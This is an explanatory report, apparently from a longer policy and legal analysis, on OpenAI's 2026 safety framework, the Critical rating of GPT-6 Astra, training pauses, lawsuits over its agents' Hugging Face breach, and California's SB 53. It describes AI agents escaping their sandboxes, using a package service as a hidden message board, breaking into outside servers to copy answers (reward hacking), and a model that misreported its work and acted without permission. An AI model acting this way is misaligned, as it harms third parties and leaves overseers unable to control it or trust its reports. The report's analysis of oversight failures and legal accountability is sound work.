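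In the 2025 version, OpenAI dropped two lower risk levels, stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further study, and added the clause on rivals' safeguards. It had previously judged protections by repeating its capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed. The new approach of assessing each safeguard separately is probably better, since a persistent attacker may still get past the protections on a model that refuses every test question. But the result depends more on judgment, which is harder for outsiders to check.

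In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how it meets its legal duties. It said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. The older framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so it can cover a dangerous model that SB 53 misses, according to OpenAI (2026).

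The 2025 version also said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described a revision as future work, although the company had said eleven days earlier that a model might already be Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the planned changes as a rewrite. OpenAI had not promised the update, but without it the company had no published standard for the Critical level when it needed one.

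### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running it. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small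 group of trusted testers could use its strongest cyber abilities.

In August, OpenAI continued some training of Astra under the new controls and delayed many other tasks. OpenAI can argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by then, and a fair reading of the framework requires only that before work resumes. But OpenAI wrote those safeguards while it was already developing the model that needed them, so nobody outside the company could have predicted what would count as adequate.

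The release is also hard to assess from outside. In tests using prompts designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best earlier public model. OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra didn't refuse. In another test, OpenAI gave each model very hard tasks and a tempting chance to break into surrounding systems. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

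These are large improvements, though they come from OpenAI's own tests. Under the framework, OpenAI chooses a minimum effectiveness for each safeguard. *Path to Astra* reports the results but not those minimums, so readers cannot tell how far 91.5% was above the minimum. None of OpenAI's three announcements about Astra in August and on 1 September mentions what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

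### The training pauses

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks | To secure its research systems after the Hugging Face breach |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Astra might be Critical |
| Until 28 August | Held back a large reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements |
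| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

Only the pause of 7 August followed directly from a risk level in the framework. The two-week pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra. Seetharaman of Reuters reported that OpenAI stopped "much of its model development". OpenAI described a narrower pause, limited to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company also briefly stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then let the work resume case by case.

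The framework requires OpenAI to review its safeguards if it finds they are not working, but does not expressly require it to pause training. OpenAI therefore arguably did more in July and August than it had promised. The company said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no sum. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. This figure is separate from the 2023 pledge, which was for research.

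On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) points out that the improvements made after the July breach had not been enough.

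EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this second escape. The company published its own account within a week. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. If OpenAI adopts this as a binding rule, its framework will cover training much more directly than the 2025 version does.

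### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it wrote better than OpenAI's earlier models and finished more difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

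OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* described the decision as a delay. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), falls somewhere between the two. According to EconoTimes' summary, OpenAI said it had held back models, including this one, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI probably lost weeks of sales from a better model but kept its place among the leading developers.

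The fault resembles the one in the earlier hypothetical, where a developer must decide whether to release a model that hides its mistakes. OpenAI made the choice that most of the moral theories would favour, though no American AI statute required it to.

The framework did not clearly require it either. Deception is not one of the three tracked abilities and has no High or Critical level. It matters indirectly, because OpenAI must show that a model with dangerous abilities will not misuse them on its own, and the 2025 text lists "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception as one way to show this. The framework therefore gave OpenAI a good reason to hold back a more deceptive successor to a Critical model. But it set no numerical threshold that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI will hold its next model to the same standard.

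### Telling principle from pressure

OpenAI's rating of Astra is the strongest evidence for the framework. OpenAI had defined Critical more than a year earlier, and its own evaluations showed that the model might qualify. The company could have interpreted an ambiguous result as High and avoided the restrictions on development. Altman presented the slowdown as keeping an old promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

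All these decisions came after the July breach, however, when reporters and officials were watching OpenAI closely. The company admitted in August that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra eight days after the second escape and about two weeks after Altman endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could have influenced its decisions either way, because investors dislike both delays and public disasters.

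The timing of OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra matters when judging the company's motives. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that OpenAI holds back unsafe models on principle or only under pressure. Suppose also that a principled company would have shelved the model in September 2026 with a probability of 80%, and one that responds only to pressure with a probability of 60%. The observer's confidence that OpenAI acts on principle should then rise from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. If OpenAI had shelved the model in a year with little pressure, when a company that responds only to pressure would have done so perhaps 10% of the time, that confidence should rise to about 89%.

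OpenAI probably has some of the evidence that would settle the matter. A dated recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group would show whether safety staff or communications staff first proposed stopping the release. Comparing the alignment scores OpenAI required before it tested GPT-6.1 Astra with those for GPT-6.2 Astra would show whether it kept the same standard. A list of earlier models that OpenAI delayed or abandoned without telling anyone would be stronger evidence, since nobody outside the company was pressing it to stop those. If the list is empty, either the earlier models were safe enough or the company became stricter only after the breach.

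A precaution such as a pause protects people even when a company takes it under pressure, and regulators inspect factories because pressure works. The motive still matters for predicting what OpenAI will do once attention moves elsewhere, because the monitoring will continue to add about a fifth to the cost of running its models.

The framework also depends on a promise of resources like the one OpenAI made in 2023. Good release decisions require good tests, and the chief executive decides how many people and how much compute to give to testing. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the breach. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders cannot settle the question without OpenAI's staffing figures, just as they could not check the 20% pledge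 without its computing figures.

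## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and what general law requires

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 began after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. No AI statute set rules for how OpenAI ran the tests that went wrong. California's SB 53 did not require the company to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The statute counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. But AI developers must also obey general law, such as negligence law and the rules against misleading the public. Two states and a nonprofit are now using general law against OpenAI in court.

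### How the agents reached outside systems

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own with computer tools. OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often have no internet access. In 2026 the sandboxes could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the breach to that service. On 12 May an agent used the service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through the service, partly by using information in the notes.

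In June and July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It left out the safeguards it uses in its products because they would have hidden what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93% of those that agents discussed in their notes during the breach. Agents that were stuck looked for an answer to copy, a form of cheating that researchers call reward hacking. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions, found login credentials that its users had left exposed online, and used these along with flaws in Hugging Face's software to break in.

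Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading software would accept, but they had read a public version of the grading rules that demanded more. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

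### The warnings OpenAI had

| 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the notes, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not pass the significance on to the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Agents probing the research network and communicating through the package service | On-call staff advised that the tests need not stop |
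| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the service and overloaded it | Took the service offline, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the tests and, a day later, linked them to the Hugging Face breach |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, one day after testing resumed. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

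OpenAI says the people in charge of the July response did not know about the notes or understand their importance. But by the company's own timeline, the staff who investigated the June alert had already worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board. That finding did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests.

Accounts of how OpenAI discovered the breach differ. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI then told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day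 as a customer worried about its own data. On either account, OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents were attacking another company.

### Negligence and the standard of care

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. None of these requirements depends on a pledge or an AI statute.

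Duty is probably the easiest element to prove. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their own lack of ordinary care, and a company that trains software to break into computers can foresee that an escape would hurt strangers.

Whether OpenAI was careless depends on the standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a reasonable actor. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a comparison. An actor is negligent if it skips a precaution when

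cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose that monitoring a series of tests costs $2 million and would reliably prevent an escape that would cost outsiders $50 million. If the chance of an escape is 1%, the expected harm is $500,000 and a reasonable company could skip the monitoring. If agents have already escaped once and the chance is now 10%, the expected harm is $5 million and skipping the monitoring is negligent. The warnings may therefore have made a precaution that was optional in April compulsory by 7 July.

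OpenAI has a serious defence for the events of May, but it is much weaker for July. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and it describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. It was also running the tests to make its products safer, and it could not have measured the models' abilities with every safeguard switched on. By July, however, OpenAI had evidence that agents could get through the package service, and it restarted the tests anyway. It could also have watched the agents while measuring their abilities, since a monitor can alert staff without limiting what a model can do.

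OpenAI's own findings help a plaintiff prove causation. The company estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI can reply that it improved its monitoring after studying the breach, so an earlier version might have missed the signs. Ending the June test might also not have prevented the breach, because the agents used a different flaw in July.

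A company might also argue that its carelessness did not cause the harm because the agents acted on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a California law has barred the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm" since January 2026. The company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

The plaintiff's biggest problem may be the kind of harm it suffered. Courts usually refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak emptied the surrounding neighbourhood, because the gas had not damaged their property. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and repair its systems. It would have a better claim than those businesses if a court accepted that altering its servers had damaged its property,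 but copied code and lost working time are harder to treat as property damage. If the agents had instead disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the death would clearly be a kind of harm that negligence law covers.

### Why custom and statutes are not a complete defence

In response to California's suit, OpenAI said that "every major AI lab" had identified the same problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Showing that competitors take the same risks can help a defendant, because a jury may treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable. But courts have refused to treat it as conclusive since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats.

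In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed the forecasts that had sent other tugs into shelter. A federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable in 1932, even though hardly any tug owners supplied radios when the storm hit. Judge Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt new devices, and that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

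The comparison with OpenAI is close on availability, since a radio was cheap and already on sale, and OpenAI already had the monitoring software. OpenAI was using it on many of its training runs and on most of the work that agents did for its own programmers, but not on the tests that led to the breach. The comparison is weaker on reliability, because people in 1928 knew that a radio could receive a weather report, while researchers were still learning how well a monitor could catch a misbehaving agent.

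Voluntary commitments can affect negligence cases even if nobody can enforce them directly. When several developers promise in their safety frameworks to monitor their agents and one does not, a plaintiff can cite the others' promises as evidence that monitoring was practical. The defendant's own framework is evidence that it knew about the danger.

Obeying a statute is also usually only a minimum. Under section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, a defendant that obeyed a statute can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have done more. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit on an icy road can still be driving too fast. So even if OpenAI met every duty under SB 53, a court could still find that it was negligent to restart its tests. Congress could change this by passing a law that replaced state negligence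 claims, as it has for some medical devices.

### When a company has undertaken to protect others

People generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who starts a rescue must carry it out with reasonable care. Section 324A of the same *Restatement* extends this idea to safety services. The plaintiff must show that the defendant undertook a service for someone else, should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect a third person, and performed it carelessly, causing that person physical harm. The plaintiff must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed to the third person, or that somebody relied on the defendant to do the work.

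Suppose a developer tells a hospital that it will monitor the hospital's AI agent for dangerous errors, so the hospital stops checking the agent's prescriptions. The developer then turns off the monitoring to save money, and a patient receives a fatal dose. The patient's family could probably sue the developer, even though the patient never dealt with it, because the developer had undertaken a service that protected patients and the hospital had relied on that service.

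This rule is hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach. When OpenAI told the public that it tested its models safely, it was describing its own business, which is not obviously a service to someone else. Hugging Face would have to show that it relaxed its own security because it trusted OpenAI, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it did. The rule's requirement of physical harm is another obstacle. California's Supreme Court has also read the rule narrowly. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), it rejected a claim by women with silicone breast implants against Dow Chemical, which had studied the toxicity of silicone for its affiliate Dow Corning.

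A general pledge to the White House or at the Seoul summit is therefore unlikely to make a developer liable under section 324A. A specific promise to a customer, or an outside auditor's agreement to check a developer's safeguards, is much more likely to do so.

### Misleading claims about safety

Deception law deals with what a company says, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that the company tested its models carelessly. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choices. Under California's similar Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but not that anyone lost money.

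California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its reasoning monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". If OpenAI promised constant oversight of all its tests, the promise was false. If it said only that it monitored many of its training runs, the statement was true, and California would have to argue that it left a misleading impression. OpenAI could also contend that people choose ChatGPT for its answers and do not care how the company tests unreleased models. That argument would be harder to make about business customers, some of whom give OpenAI's agents access to their own networks.

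Securities law protects investors in a similar way, but private plaintiffs usually have to prove more. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, an investor must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material. The investor must also show that they relied on the statement when buying or selling shares and lost money because of it. The rule covers private share sales as well as those on an exchange.

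Suppose a company in OpenAI's position had told investors in June that none of its test agents could reach the internet. The statement would have been false, since some had been doing so since 26 May. But an executive who had never heard about the May incident might have made it without knowing it was false or being reckless about its truth, and most courts look mainly at what the people who made or approved a statement knew. Poor internal communication can therefore protect a company from a fraud claim even though it supports a negligence claim. But if a company sells shares to the public and its registration statement contains a material falsehood, investors can sue it under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that anyone meant to mislead them.

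Courts also dismiss claims based on puffery, general praise that no reasonable investor would rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court held that an insurer's broad statements about its integrity and its commitment to obeying regulations were too generic to support a fraud claim. But a court allowed investors to sue Massey Energy over statements about its safety record after an explosion killed 29 miners at one of its coal mines in 2010. The case later settled for $265 million. An AI developer's statement that "we take safety seriously" is closer to Cigna's statements, while "we monitor every test" is closer to Massey's.

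### Where the lawsuits stand

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Main legal basis | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June; request for an urgent order on 28 September | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | A halt to new models without independent guardrails; no minors on ChatGPT |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | 29 September | California's computer crime law | An order to stop further hacking by agents |
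| California | 16 November | Public nuisance, unfair competition | Changes to OpenAI's conduct, repayment of gains, fines |

The nonprofit LASST accuses OpenAI of having "knowingly and without permission" entered Hugging Face's computers or caused others to enter them, and of taking data. The difficulty is proving that OpenAI acted knowingly. Some agents recorded in their reasoning that they were attacking another company, but a court would have to decide whether a company knows what its software has written. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI removes a defence but does not establish that OpenAI knew. LASST could also try to show that people at OpenAI knew. It argues that the company was aware that hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The June alert helps that argument, but OpenAI could have known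 that agents had misused an internal service without knowing that they would enter Hugging Face's computers.

OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". It could also question whether LASST has the right to sue, because the computer crime law gives that right to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data. If LASST won, the order it wants would be more useful to the public than a payment to one victim (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

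California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a clearer right to sue. In his complaint, he calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. He also relies on OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that other cases involved Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. That count does not show how serious the typical case was. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give details of every case and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the suit unfairly singles it out.

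To prove a public nuisance, California must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. The state has used this law against manufacturers before. In 2017, an appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes because they had promoted the paint while knowing its dangers. OpenAI could reply that its agents broke into particular private systems and did not interfere with any public right. California's answer is that the testing endangers every computer connected to the internet.

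The possible fine varies widely depending on what a court counts as a violation. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation, or about $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents once. But courts can count misleading statements instead. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the court counted many thousands of communications separately.

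Florida's case began before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the breach. The original complaint concerned ChatGPT's effects on users and included claims of negligence and false assurances of safety, according to PPC Land (2026). In September the state added the agents' break-ins to its reasons for urgent action, Sutton (2026) reported in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. Attorney General James Uthmeier argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. Stan (2026) writes in *Stop calling it safe* that the emergency order Florida seeks would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails.

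Before granting such an order ahead of trial, a court normally has to find that the plaintiff is likely to win, that waiting would cause harm that money could not later repair, and that the order serves the public interest. The repeated escapes support Florida's argument that waiting is dangerous. But a halt to model development goes far beyond a complaint about how ChatGPT treats its users, and OpenAI had already paused its most advanced training when Florida made the request.

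Other states have asked questions without suing. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI was still testing it in private. The difference matters legally because much of the law on dangerous products protects people from things a company has sold or supplied, and the main danger here came from this unreleased model.

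### Whether liability will make companies promise less

Liability gives cautious lawyers another reason to advise against pledges, and even more reason to keep them vague, since courts excuse vague promotional claims as puffery. A company that promises to monitor every test takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "prioritise safety", although the specific promise is far more useful to the public. Deception law could therefore discourage the specific commitments that outsiders can check.

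The public may lose little if companies withdraw their pledges. A vague pledge commits a company to little and gives the public little, so withdrawing it does little harm. A company that makes no pledges can still face negligence claims, because the standard of care applies whether or not it has promised anything. Companies also have reasons to make specific promises despite the risk of liability. A hospital or bank may refuse to buy an agent unless the contract states how the seller will monitor it, and a statute such as SB 53 can require a company to publish its safety policy and follow it.

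The worry is more serious for candour after an accident. OpenAI published a detailed timeline that includes the alert of 27 June, which plaintiffs can now use. A company that expects this may publish less next time, and other developers would learn less about how agents escape. Courts already address part of this problem by generally barring plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence. That rule protects OpenAI's new monitoring but not its description of what went wrong.

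American aviation law goes further by barring anyone from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a crash in a suit for damages, although the facts behind the report remain available. Lawmakers could give the same protection to AI incident reports that companies file with a public body. The protection should not cover the underlying records, or a company could hide its carelessness by reporting it.

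### Harm that lawsuits cannot prevent or repay

Courts mostly award damages after someone has been harmed. The threat of damages can make a company more careful, but only if the company expects victims to identify it and prove their case. Hugging Face could compare its records with OpenAI's and confirm the source of the attack within hours of OpenAI's call. The victim of a less noticeable intrusion might never find out whose agent was responsible. Courts are also slow. By the time a judge rules on a test from July 2026, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times. A judge can issue an injunction earlier, but needs evidence of the danger, and the developer holds most of it.

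Catastrophic risks create a further problem, because no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm to society is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is $500 million. Spending $2 billion to remove the risk would benefit society, but a company concerned only with money would not do it. Its directors and investors risk even less, since they are not normally liable for the company's debts.

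Congress faced a version of this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance, and since 1975 they have also had to contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any plant exceeds that cover. In return, the law caps their total liability. The fund gives every operator a financial interest in the safety of other plants, and insurers can charge careless operators more before an accident happens. A similar scheme for AI developers would need insurers who can estimate the risk, but they have no accident record comparable to that of power plants. The public would also bear any loss above the cap.

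## How California's SB 53 holds companies to frameworks they write themselves

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow the safety framework it has published. The law can therefore apply before anyone is harmed, whereas courts usually act afterward. A company that skips a promised test breaks the law even if its model never hurts anyone, but the company writes the framework itself and can revise what it promises.

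### From a promise to a legal duty

The statute, which AGORA reproduces, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

A large developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exemption among the amendments that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. A company may black out parts of the framework to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the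 full text for five years.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, but the state does not set the level of safety, and no official has to approve the text. A company that writes "we use outside testers when our safety team thinks it useful" has described an approach to outside testing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

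An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, regardless of their own policies. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. After the Hugging Face breach fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have accepted SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

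### One promise, from publication to revision

Suppose a large developer publishes a framework in January. In it, the company promises to give an outside firm 20 working days to try to defeat the safeguards on any model with dangerous hacking skills before releasing it. In June, the company moves up the launch of such a model and gives the firm eight days. The company writes in the model's system card that outside testing "followed our framework".

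The company has probably broken the law twice, once by cutting the tests short and once by saying it had followed the framework. The good-faith exemption might excuse the statement if the people who wrote the system card reasonably believed that the firm had its full 20 days, but it would not excuse the missing tests.

Nobody could detect this from the system card alone. An employee who assesses the company's risks could report it to the Attorney General, and the statute forbids the company from retaliating. The Attorney General could then ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, or $2 million here. If the early launch earned the company an extra $40 million, it would still be $38 million ahead after paying the maximum. The fine therefore matters mostly because it may come with consequences such as bad publicity, lost customers and other lawsuits.

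In July the company replaces the 20 days with a promise to use outside testers "where appropriate". Its published justification is that different models need different amounts of testing. The new version does not excuse the breach in June, but the company can lawfully give its next model three days. It must still report how far outside evaluators were involved, so readers may see that it now tests less.

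On a literal reading, the 30-day period would also let the company change its framework on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the change on 1 July. Anyone who checked its website on launch day would think the old promise still applied. But a court might refuse to count the unpublished version, and a claim on launch day to be following "our framework" could be misleading.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

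The first known accusation that a company had violated the law came within six weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first OpenAI model rated High for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul signers, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

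The missing safeguards were meant to stop a misaligned model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said the framework required them only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability and so didn't need the safeguards.

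OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's system card to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that after reading the documents "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research,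 tool use, and complex execution". The same passage describes a user steering the model while it works, so the model may handle long tasks without working independently for long. But that distinction is a thin basis for deciding whether a safeguard is compulsory.

OpenAI's rule may be sensible policy, since a model that can hack but cannot act alone for long is less likely to cause a disaster by itself. It is less convincing as a reading of what the company had promised, because OpenAI spelled out the condition in the same document where it announced that the model did not meet that condition. The duty to follow a framework becomes much weaker if a developer can decide on release day what its framework means.

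A court would have to decide how to read an unclear promise. Contract law often resolves an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but courts tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, which would favour OpenAI. A court might also ask whether the "clarification" was a material change, which OpenAI would have had to publish and justify as such.

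No court has had the chance to rule on this. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations, this time over the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet its legal duties. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in the framework to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full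 GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the three system cards mentions a tier.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. This defence is reasonable for cybersecurity, where a "Critical" rating for Astra probably gave readers more information than a tier would have, but it is weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not track. OpenAI did publish some relevant tests, such as whether Astra would break into surrounding systems when given an incentive to do so. But without a tier, readers cannot tell which safeguards the company had committed to using.

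If OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them, it kept its promise to assess the models but may still have breached the separate duty to publish a summary of the results. If it never assigned them, it did not follow its framework. The Attorney General could find out by asking for the internal assessments. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so OpenAI could owe up to $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or up to $12 million if it counted every missing tier.

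This allegation is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends much less on a disputed condition and anyone can search the system cards for the tiers.

### Why California sued under other laws

By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). His office had just served OpenAI with a subpoena over the Hugging Face breach and was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

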